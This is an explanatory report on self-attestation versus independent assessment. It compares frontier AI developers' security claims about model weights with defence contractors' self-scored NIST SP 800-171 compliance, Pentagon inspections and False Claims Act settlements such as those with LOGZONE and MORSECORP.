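# Self-Attestation and Independent Assessment of Frontier AI Developers

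## What is the difference between self-attestation and independent assessment?

Self-attestation is an organisation's formal statement that it meets a requirement, made without an outside check. Independent assessment is a check of an organisation's claims or practices by an outside party with no stake in the result. Most industries use both, but frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly report on their own safety and security, and outsiders can seldom check what they report.

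The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary by two bodies that publish international technical standards. It defines attestation as issuing a statement that an organisation, product or process has demonstrably met specified requirements. Before the statement is issued, someone gathers evidence, reviews it and decides whether it is enough. The statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. A "specified requirement" is a stated need or expectation, so it can be as exact as a minimum password length or as loose as "adequate security".

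ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of assessment by who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, the organisation checks itself, and the resulting statement is called a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if a consultant does it for the organisation and under its control. In a second-party assessment, a customer does the checking, and "customer" includes anyone with a user's interest in the product, such as a government purchasing office or a regulator. In a third-party assessment, the checker is an outside body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product, and the resulting statement is called a certification.

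ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An audit firm can be independent without being impartial, because the client doesn't control it but the firm wants to be hired again next year. A government buyer also has a stake in the outcome, though usually the opposite of the seller's, since the buyer suffers if the product is bad.

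### What frontier AI developers publish

The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out the severe risks it tests for, the thresholds it uses, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have stricter safeguards against the model's misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some governments have since begun to require them.

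A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its deployed models. These documents contain scattered security claims, which are statements about how well the company guards its systems. The most important claims concern model weights.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they encode what it can do. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how to protect them because theft undoes nearly every other safeguard. A thief with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. The weights are also hard to secure because paying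 customers need the model online all day. A leak cannot be undone, and by 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

### One claim, from engineer to published report

Suppose a developer wants to publish the claim "our model weights are protected against theft by criminal groups". Real developers make similar claims. According to the summary in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the security standard that Anthropic first applied in May 2025 is meant to stop weight theft by non-state attackers.

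The claim starts with an engineer answering a narrow question, such as whether the developer enforces its rule that nobody may access the model weights without a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. (Anthropic listed controls of this kind among its security plans in October 2024.) The engineer checks the settings of the main computing cluster, sees that the rule is switched on, and answers yes. That answer could be an honest mistake if a research team copied the weights to a second cluster that the engineer has never heard of. It could be optimistic if the rule covers nine machines in ten and the rest are due to be covered next week. The engineer could also lie, for example by recording a test that never took place.

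A manager then has to combine perhaps forty such answers into one. Even if all forty are good, they won't cover a route of attack that nobody asked about. The RAND team counted 38 distinct routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Qualifications also tend to drop out at this stage, so "yes, except on the older machines" becomes "yes".

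The manager also has reasons to hope the answer is yes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest inside developers, which race to release models while also judging whether those models are safe enough to release. It points to pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Better security could also slow the work of improving models. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said it would require developers to cut systems off from outside networks and restrict what employees can access (Financial Times, quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

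A manager can deceive without making a false statement. A manager who knows about the second cluster can define it as outside the scope of the review. Honest and misleading claims are hardest to tell apart on scope, because every claim needs some boundary. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter standard, Anthropic amended a footnote listing the attackers the standard excluded. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new text excluded other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic announced and logged the change, so it did not conceal it. But a reader who saw only the words "protected against theft" could not have known that the standard now also excluded, for example, a sophisticated employee bribed by a criminal group.

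Finally, the people who write the report reduce the manager's judgement to a single sentence, with good reason, since a full list of defences would help an attacker. That sentence may already be out of date if someone has set up a third cluster since the review. The writers may also change "protected" to "strongly protected", or mention that outside testers tried to break in but omit that they succeeded. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets a reader judge whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. System cards have the same weakness. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one people are using, or that the test record is complete.

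So the sentence can be false even if everyone in the chain is honest. The absence of a theft does not show whether it is true, because a badly defended company that no capable criminal has yet attacked has the same clean record as a well-defended one.

A dispute over almost exactly this claim broke out in December 2026. RAND's study had defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 3 is roughly where a developer can keep out cybercrime groups but not states. The Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts Anthropic's reply that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. If that is right, it weakens the assessments, but it does not show that the company's own view is correct. Brundage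 and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that the company has access but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict usually lack access. A useful independent assessment needs an assessor with access and no conflict, which is why they define frontier AI auditing as resting on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

### What an assessor can be asked to find out

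Even an assessor with full access has to know which question to answer: whether the statement is true, whether the developer followed its own rules, or whether those rules are good enough. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Verification means checking whether a statement is true. In the example, the assessor would list every copy of the weights and try to reach each one without approval. ISO/IEC use the word for claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained. They use a weaker term, validation, for confirming that a claim about future use is plausible. Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that nobody had taken model weights in a particular incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An assessor with the access logs could try to verify that. The claim "Our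 weights are protected" is partly a forecast about attackers who have not tried yet. An assessor can verify that the controls exist, and test them, but can only confirm that the forecast is plausible.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its own framework requires. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent outside party do this, because people who rely on a framework may struggle to tell whether the developer follows it. It also acknowledges drawbacks, including the security risk of letting another organisation see sensitive material.

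The weakness of a compliance audit is that the developer wrote the rules it is audited against. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses from its own policy over the policy's first year, including finishing a round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and changed the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed and poorer testing. The change may well have been sensible, but an auditor checking compliance would have recorded a breach under the old policy and none under the new one for the same conduct.

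An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to control the risk. The assessor needs an external standard, such as RAND's levels, and experts may disagree about that standard. In the August 2026 Risk Report, according to Faisal, Anthropic described state attackers with novel hacking techniques, and sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It also conceded that its security for its more capable models was not good enough, and said that no other frontier developer's security was either. A company in that position could pass a compliance audit but fail an adequacy assessment.

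METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* comes close to an adequacy assessment. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, some non-public material for the review. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though it did not dispute that Anthropic had produced the report it had promised.

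People often use "audit" for all of this work. ISO/IEC define it more narrowly, as measuring something against requirements set beforehand. Brundage and colleagues use it for both verifying claims and evaluating practices against relevant standards, and they grade the confidence an audit gives on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. A developer's announcement that it has "passed an audit" therefore means little until one knows what the auditor was looking for and how much the auditor could see.

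### Why defence contracting is a useful comparison

Frontier AI has a short history of outside checks, and few cases in which someone compared a developer's report with what an inspector later found. US defence contracting has a much longer history of outside checks. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements. For years they mostly assessed themselves and reported the result to the Pentagon as a number called the SPRS score. The Pentagon's own assessors, a team called DIBCAC, then examined some of the same firms. DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities, including the major prime contractors, when the Department of Defense (2024) issued its rule for a new verification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

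The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from what the Department of Defense calls a "self-attestation" model. Under the 2024 rule, some contractors assess themselves, others must hire an authorised private assessor (a C3PAO), and those with the most demanding requirements are also assessed by DIBCAC, which in ISO/IEC's terms is the customer doing its own checking. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the requirement to use private assessors. The record therefore covers self-reporting, later checks of the self-reports, and an attempt to replace self-reporting, all against largely the same requirements.

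Defence contractors must all meet the same government standard, while each AI developer writes its own safety framework and can change it. AI developers also make many of their claims to the public, which has no contract with them and so can't withhold one as a defence contractor's customer can.

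## How did defence contractors score their own security, and how accurate were the scores?

Defence contractors scored themselves by starting at 110 and subtracting points for each security requirement they had not met. When government inspectors checked 220 contractors, about three in four fell short of the standard. This is limited evidence of dishonesty, because a contractor that accurately reported 60 points would also fall short.

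### The contract clauses

The Pentagon sets security requirements in its contracts through clauses from its purchasing rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The basic clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 (or -7012), requires "adequate security" for sensitive government information, which means at least the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Contractors must also report cyber incidents and pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle the information. The Pentagon finalised the rule in October 2016 and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

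At first, a firm bidding for work filed no score. It stated that it would implement the standard, and it needed a written plan for closing any gaps. Contractors had to file scores from November 2020, under an interim rule, Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020). The rule set out a Basic assessment, done by the contractor, and Medium and High assessments, done by the government. Under a new clause, -7019, a firm could win a contract involving this kind of information only if it had a score no more than three years old in SPRS, the Pentagon's supplier database. Another new clause, -7020, required the firm to give government assessors access to its facilities, systems and staff if the Pentagon wanted to check.

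The -7019 clause, *Notice of NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), set no minimum score. Self-assessing contractors were asked to report their total score, the date of the assessment and the date by which they expected to reach 110, and were instructed not to send the result for each requirement. So a purchasing officer who saw a score of 95 couldn't tell whether the firm had fifteen minor gaps or three serious ones.

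In February 2026 the Pentagon deleted clause -7019, renumbered -7020 and moved self-scoring into the CMMC programme, as the law firm Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains. The -7012 clause stayed in force, even after the Pentagon suspended mandatory private assessments in July 2026. The memo that carried out the suspension, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), kept NIST SP 800-171 binding and still let buyers ask for self-assessments.

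### How to compute a score

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020) sets the weights. A contractor loses 5 points for an unmet requirement if the gap could let an attacker exploit the network on a large scale or steal sensitive information, 3 points if the damage would be confined, and 1 point if the effect would be limited or indirect.

A firm starts with 110 points and loses 5 for each of 42 requirements it fails, 3 for each of another 14 and 1 for each of another 51. If it falls short on either of two more, multi-factor authentication and encryption, it loses 3 or 5 points depending on how much it has done. The last of the 110 requirements is a written security plan, which has no point value because a firm without one cannot get a score. A firm that had a plan but failed everything else would lose 210 + 42 + 51 + 10 = 313 points, giving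 it the lowest possible score, 110 − 313 = −203.

Suppose a 60-person company machines aircraft parts from Pentagon drawings. It meets 105 of the 110 requirements and has some trouble with the other five, which it has documented in its plans. Two competent assessors could score it as follows.

| Requirement | What the company has done | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | Uses it everywhere except on six old workshop computers that can't support it | −3 | 0 |
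| Validated encryption | Encrypts its drawings, but one file-sending tool uses encryption without government validation | −3 | 0 |
| Scanning for vulnerabilities | Scans the office network but not the workshop network | −5 | 0 |
| Periodic risk assessment | Has never done one | −3 | −3 |
| Testing the response to a cyberattack | Has a response plan but has never rehearsed it | −1 | −1 |
| **Score** | | **95** | **106** |

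Both assessors can cite the rules. The Department of Defense gives almost no credit for partial work. In its own example, a roll-out of multi-factor authentication that is 75% complete counts as "not implemented". On that reading, the company loses 3 points for the six workshop computers. But under the same document, assessors are to count a requirement as implemented despite isolated, lasting exceptions, such as specialised manufacturing equipment, provided the security plan describes them. Assessors must judge for themselves whether a twenty-year-old computer wired to a lathe is specialised equipment.

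It is similarly unclear what qualifies as "isolated use" of unvalidated encryption, which counts as implemented if the company has a plan to fix it. Use in a single tool may not be isolated if most of the company's drawings are sent out through that tool.

The scanning result depends on which networks the assessment covers. The requirements apply to systems that hold sensitive government information, so a manager who believes the drawings stay on the office network will leave out the workshop network. If a machinist has been carrying drawings across on a USB stick, the workshop belongs in the assessment, and its other faults count too. If anyone can use the workshop computers and nobody controls the USB sticks, the company loses another 5 points for each. The strict assessor's score then drops to 85, while the lenient assessor's is 106, though both assessed the same building on the same day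 and neither lied.

The current rules, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, keep the weights and are stricter about evidence. An assessor may count a requirement as met only if the evidence satisfies every applicable part of it, and drafts don't qualify as evidence. But documented exceptions, temporary deficiencies and requirements the assessor judges not applicable can still count as met, which leaves much of the disagreement unresolved.

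### What inspectors found

The Pentagon rates its confidence in any self-assessed score as "Low" because the contractor produced it. In a Medium assessment, trained government staff read the contractor's security plan and look for descriptions that don't meet the requirements. In a High assessment, they also ask for proof, such as recent scan results or a demonstration of multi-factor authentication.

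The Pentagon had evidence of widespread security failings before it had contractors' scores. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million for its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). Seventeen dropped out because their contract had expired or they kept no sensitive government information on their own networks. The auditors found deficiencies at all nine that remained, including weak passwords, unrepaired vulnerabilities and problems with multi-factor authentication. They also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

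All nine firms had deficiencies, but the auditors did not choose them at random, and nine is a small sample. Even in a random sample of nine, if 72% of all contractors had deficiencies, all nine firms would have them about one time in twenty.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits covering 29 contractors. Four of the audits found weak login controls, and four found slow handling of known vulnerabilities. The auditors tested only selected requirements and counted the weaknesses by audit, so these results can't be used to calculate a failure rate for contractors. The report does show that the Pentagon was slow to start checking. As of October 2023, 24 recommendations about its oversight of contractors were still open, some of them after four years. In one of the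 five audits, which covered academic and research contractors, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy objected that applying the changes to contracts awarded before November 2020 would be a substantial burden.

The best available figure for contractors as a whole comes from DIBCAC, the Pentagon's assessment team. Its director, John Ellis, told the cybersecurity news site README that three-quarters of the 220 contractors it had assessed over three years had failed to implement baseline controls. Those that failed had to sign agreements to fix the gaps, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. Ellis also told an industry audience that only 25% of assessed companies complied, according to PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program*.

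DIBCAC's 220 firms were not a random sample either, and they made up less than 0.3% of the roughly 80,000 contractors that hold this kind of information. The team began with some of the Pentagon's "largest contractors", according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. A later report, Inside Defense's *DCMA to allow updates on scores for contractor cyber regime compliance*, describes the assessments as voluntary and puts the team at 40 assessors. Large firms that volunteer for inspection are probably better defended than small ones that don't, so the share falling short across the industry may well have been higher than three-quarters.

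"Falling short" covers a wide range of scores, however. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, by two DIBCAC officials (Henderson and Spence, 2022), lists the ten requirements that contractors failed most often. Validated encryption came first and multi-factor authentication second, and all five of the machining company's problems are on the list. A firm that failed all ten and nothing else would score between 74 and 78. A firm missing one minor requirement would score 109, but it would be non-compliant too, as would a firm at −100.

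More importantly, Ellis's figure compares firms with the standard, not with the scores they had filed. The Pentagon should be able to compare filed scores with inspection results, because its procedure for a High assessment begins with the contractor submitting a self-assessment, which the inspectors then review. The figures Ellis gave publicly don't include that comparison. Even if they did, they might overstate how accurate contractors' scores usually are, since a firm scoring itself just before an inspection has more reason to be careful than one filling in a form to win a contract.

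GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) examined the Pentagon's plans for CMMC but did not test contractors' scores. It cites the Inspector General's 2019 findings as the reason for creating the programme. GAO also found that the Pentagon's own systems for this kind of information met only 78% of the same requirements, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Itself Not Meeting CMMC Standards*. The Pentagon wasn't bidding for its own contracts, so an organisation can evidently miss many of these requirements without a commercial motive to cut corners.

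### What contractors say about their own scores

CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, commissions a yearly survey of them. For its *2026 State of The Defense Industrial Base* (2026), the polling firm Merrill Research questioned 302 contractors in May 2026. Respondents reported their own scores, which nobody checked against SPRS. MeriTalk (2026) gives the average scores since the survey began, along with the share of score-filers who were "extremely or very confident" that their score was accurate.

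| Year | Average reported score | Very or extremely confident in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | |
| 2023 | −15 | |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

If this survey is roughly right, Ellis's inspectors would have found most firms short of the standard even if every firm had scored itself accurately. In 2022, around the time Ellis said that three-quarters of inspected firms fell short, contractors in the survey were reporting an average score of −25, so many of them evidently admitted that they were nowhere near compliance. Even an average of +51 is 59 points below full compliance.

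The recent rise is harder to interpret. The approach of CMMC may have led contractors to improve their security, or to score themselves more generously. Part of the 45-point jump between 2024 and 2025 may also come from a change in who answered, unless the pollsters questioned the same firms each year. Other answers suggest that gaps remain. Only 63% of the 2026 respondents said they had adopted multi-factor authentication, and only 44% said they had adopted vulnerability management, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

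*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that David Schneer, who runs Merrill Research, called the gap between rising scores and falling confidence the year's "most striking finding". Only 67% of respondents, or about 200 firms, had filed a score. Of those, 35%, or roughly 70 firms, lacked high confidence in the score they had given the government. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Firms may have become less sure of their scores because they had learned what an assessor would ask for, in which case the doubters of 2026 could be better informed than the confident firms of 2024. CyberSheath also benefits commercially when contractors doubt their own scores.

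A second survey from the same summer covered 273 contractors and was run for Kiteworks, another company that sells to firms with compliance problems. MeriTalk reports that 96% were confident their score would hold up under review, but only 60% had a current score on file. At least 36% were confident in a score that was out of date or that they had never filed. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* presents this mismatch as a reason to gather better evidence, which Kiteworks sells products to help with. "Confident" is a weaker claim than "very confident", which may explain some of the gap between 96% and the first survey's 65%, but neither figure measures how many scores are right.

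### Why scores go wrong

Contractors probably often misunderstand the requirements. In CyberSheath's survey, 40% rated the difficulty of understanding them at 8 or more out of 10, down from 54% in 2024. The requirement that DIBCAC most often found unmet is one of the easiest to fail in good faith. A company can buy software that uses a government-approved encryption algorithm and reasonably think it has complied, but the software or device that runs the algorithm needs its own validation. Firms don't subtract points for faults they don't know about, so honest mistakes of this kind raise scores and don't cancel out across firms.

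In wishful scoring, by contrast, the firm knows about the gap and resolves the doubt in its own favour. It might count a roll-out planned for next month as finished, or call an awkward network out of scope without checking where the files go. Firms can benefit from doing this when they score themselves. According to PubKGroup, Kelly Fletcher, a Pentagon technology official, said that self-attestation puts companies that spend money on security at a potential disadvantage against those that just say they are secure. Contractors can update their scores as often as they like, but purchasing officials can see the full history, including any sudden jump before a big contract, and this may restrain wishful scoring. None of the surveys or audits measures how often it happens.

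Many contractors also rely on someone else's judgement. MeriTalk reports that 97% of the surveyed firms that had been externally assessed had used a service provider or adviser to prepare, and in about a quarter of cases the outside help seems to have replaced work by the firm's own staff. A manager who signs off a consultant's score may be sincere but have little idea whether it is right. Only 63% of the assessed firms passed first time, so paid help did not guarantee a pass. The survey did not establish whether advisers had made mistakes or clients had ignored their advice. Firms that hire advisers to prepare for an inspection may also differ from firms that just file a score.

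Some contractors do lie, and the next section covers cases in which the government alleged it. Nobody knows how many do, and technical failings alone can't show it. By October 2023 the DoD Office of Inspector General had helped the Justice Department with five investigations of contractors suspected of misstating their compliance. All five had failed to deal with known vulnerabilities promptly, but auditors had found the same weakness in four of their five ordinary audits. An unrepaired server looks the same whether the manager who signed the score didn't know about it, hoped to fix it soon or decided to hide it. Estimating how common each cause is would require inspecting a random sample of firms, comparing the results with the firms' own answers, and finding out what the people who signed had known. Inspectors have checked a few hundred firms that were not chosen at random, and investigators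 have tried to find out what the signers knew at a handful of firms already under suspicion.

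## What do False Claims Act cases reveal about false security claims?

False Claims Act cases show that a contractor's score can be wrong by more than 200 points and stay in the Pentagon's database for over two years. The person who exposes the false score is usually an insider. The cases don't show how many contractors file false scores. All six cases described here ended with the organisation paying a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

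### How the Act works

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The claim is usually an invoice, and it can be false even if the firm did the work and charged the agreed price. If a contract requires certain security measures and the firm bills while hiding that it lacks them, the government can argue that it paid for something it did not get. The Act also covers false statements that support a claim. These can include a false security score, because contractors needed a score to win work involving sensitive information.

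Under the False Claims Act, a firm acts "knowingly" if it knows the information is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to defraud it. Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness fall outside the definition.

If the owner of the machining company whose drawings travelled to the workshop on a USB stick had sincerely misread the encryption rule, he or she would not be liable, but an owner who knew about the USB stick and still left the workshop out of the assessment probably would be. Wishful scoring is harder to classify. An owner who suspects that the drawings travel by USB stick and chooses not to ask comes close to deliberate ignorance, but the government's lawyers would have to prove the suspicion.

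The falsehood must also be "material", meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government regularly pays such claims in full while knowing that firms have broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. Defence contractors could cite this ruling, because when Pentagon inspectors found firms short of the standard, they had them sign agreements to fix the gaps. The obvious reply is that the government doesn't know there are gaps to fix when a firm reports a perfect score of 110.

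A firm that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

### Suits by whistleblowers

Private citizens can bring suits on the government's behalf, called *qui tam* suits. Willett (2026) set out the procedure in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a ruling for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The whistleblower files the suit under seal and serves it only on the government, which has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. Courts can extend this deadline for good cause. If the government declines, the whistleblower can go ahead alone.

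A successful whistleblower receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, according to *Our Successes*, a page by Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The higher shares go to those who litigate without the government's help.

The government keeps control of a whistleblower's case even if it first declined to join. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, and lost her job the day she reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration. She sued in January 2021. The government let her proceed alone, but later intervened and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy. Judge Willett upheld the dismissal in November 2026.

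The court also rejected Jackson's retaliation claim. The Act protects employees who try to stop false claims, but they must show that the employer knew they were doing so. An engineer who tells a manager that the servers are unpatched may therefore have weaker protection than one who says the company is billing the Pentagon based on a false score.

Defendants have argued that the Constitution bars whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act because they give government power to people who don't answer to the President. A federal judge in Florida agreed in 2024. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court unanimously overturned that ruling, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) recounts. It held that whistleblowers are not government officers, so the constitutional rules for appointing officers don't apply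 to them. It sent two other questions back to the lower court: whether the suits take executive power away from the President, and whether they interfere with the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

Whistleblowers can still sue, but challenges to their suits were also pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Cleary Gottlieb's *FCA Provisions Survive Constitutional Challenge in Eleventh Circuit For Now* reports that two Fifth Circuit judges had already expressed constitutional doubts about the suits in 2025, and that one of them asked for a suitable case in which to revisit the question.

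The government recovered $6.88 billion under the Act in fiscal year 2025, for all kinds of fraud, and $5.34 billion of it came from whistleblower suits, according to the law firm Phelps Dunbar. If the courts struck down these suits, the government could still bring its own cases, but it would have to find them itself.

### LOGZONE: from 110 to −170

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, won Navy contracts in March 2021 and November 2022 to provide inventory and facilities services for the Naval Oceanographic Command at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. On October 13, 2021, it filed a perfect score of 110. On February 2, 2024, DIBCAC, the Pentagon's own assessment team, finished assessing the company and gave it a score of −170. These dates come from the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with LOGZONE, signed in June 2026.

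LOGZONE's perfect score was more than 27 months old when inspectors contradicted it, taking off 280 of a possible 313 points and leaving a score of −170. This was a Medium assessment, based mainly on the contractor's security plan, so some of the lost points may reflect bad paperwork rather than missing defences. The inspectors were also judging the company as it stood in 2024. Still, a fall from full compliance to −170 in that time would be extraordinary, and the Department of Justice alleged that LOGZONE had been falling short since May 2021.

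The government based its legal claim on LOGZONE's invoices, not on its score. It alleged that the company billed the Navy from May 2021 to March 2025 while knowing that it had not met clause -7012, the basic security clause. That period starts five months before the company filed its score of 110, so a contractor can face liability for its invoices whether or not it has filed a false score.

The period also includes the 13 months after the inspection, when the Navy kept paying even though the Pentagon's inspectors now knew about the failings too. At a trial, LOGZONE could have argued that those payments showed the security requirements were not material. The government could have answered that the officials who paid the invoices had not inspected the company, and that after February 2024 LOGZONE could hardly claim it didn't know about the failings. Because the case settled, that dispute was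 never decided.

LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 plus interest. Half of the $507,144 was restitution, meaning repayment of the government's loss. The law firm Alston & Bird describes paying twice the restitution as typical for settlements under the Act. If a court had found the same loss, $253,572, and tripled it, the company would have owed $760,716 before penalties. If a court had instead treated the full $682,193 the Navy paid under the two contracts as the loss, the tripled figure would have been just over $2 million.

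The restitution alone came to 37% of those payments. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) calls this significant because LOGZONE was not selling the Navy cybersecurity products or services. The firm also notes that the case began with the government's own assessment and involved no whistleblower. The Department of Justice's settlement announcement, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, describes the claims as allegations only, with no determination of liability. It does not allege that anyone stole data.

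### MORSECORP: from 104 to −142

The case of MORSECORP, a Cambridge, Massachusetts, company with Army and Air Force contracts, provides the clearest evidence of the six because the company admitted the facts. In its *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the Department of Justice, MORSECORP admitted that it filed a score of 104 on January 21, 2021, and that for the three years up to that day it had lacked a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. A firm needs a security plan to get a score.

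In May 2022 MORSECORP hired a cybersecurity consultant to look for gaps. On July 27 the consultant told the company that its score was −142, which was 246 points below the score it had reported. Only about 22% of the security controls were fully in place. The consultant proposed 72 plans for fixing the rest, of which 28 dealt only with documentation and 44 involved technical work.

MORSECORP did not change its score. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the company's head of security, Kevin Berich, sued in January 2023. The government subpoenaed the company about its cybersecurity on March 9. On June 15, 2023, MORSECORP replaced the 104 with 57, a score from an outside party. It reported 82 that October and 110 in May 2024.

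The score of 104 therefore stood for almost 29 months, and for almost 11 of those the company had the consultant's score of −142. The two periods should be judged differently, because a claim that begins as an error can become a knowing falsehood if the company learns it is wrong and leaves it uncorrected. MORSECORP did not admit that it knew 104 was wrong when it filed the score, and a firm that had only just written its security plan might have misunderstood a great deal. But after July 2022 it could no longer have thought that 104 was safe to leave in the database.

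This gives firms a reason not to check their security, since a consultant's findings may later prove what the firm knew. The Act's definition of "knowingly" partly addresses this by including deliberate ignorance, but a decision not to look is far harder to prove than knowledge documented in a consultant's dated letter. MORSECORP might have avoided much of its trouble by promptly filing the bad score, because the Pentagon's clause set no minimum. The company did eventually file a score of 57.

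MORSECORP paid $4.6 million plus interest, of which $2.3 million was restitution. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company also paid $198,616 towards Berich's legal costs and may not charge its own to government contracts. The settlement does not protect individual managers from liability or the company from criminal charges. Although MORSECORP's scores were off by slightly less than LOGZONE's, it paid nine times as much. Settlement amounts depend partly on how much the government paid under the contracts, so they are a poor measure of how badly a firm misreported.

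### Four other settlements

In October 2021 the Justice Department began its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which uses the Act against organisations that misrepresent their security to the government. The table covers four other settlements, two of them with universities.

| Organisation | Settled | What the government or whistleblower alleged | Who exposed it | Data breach | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
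| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | Misrepresented its compliance with security requirements | A former employee | Suit described state-sponsored hacking attempts | $9 million |
| Penn State | 2024 | Gave false dates for fixing known gaps | A former chief information officer of a university laboratory | None alleged | $1.25 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | Used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 contracts | A former director of engineering | None alleged | $8.4 million |
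| Georgia Tech | 2025 | Filed a score that described no real system | Two former members of the security team | None alleged | $875,000 |

The universities' cases show that a score can mislead even if it is not inflated. Penn State had filed scores that acknowledged gaps. The Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M* describes allegations that the university misstated when it would close those gaps and did not follow through on its plans. The allegations covered 15 contracts between 2018 and 2023. A purchasing officer who received an honest score of, say, 60 and a false promise of 110 by next spring would still be misinformed.

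The Georgia Tech case is an extreme example of the scope problem. In December 2020 the university and its contracting arm filed a score of 98 for the whole campus. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government alleged that the campus had no single computer system to which the score could apply, and that the score was based on a "fictitious" environment. A laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research for the Pentagon also allegedly ran no anti-virus software until December 2021.

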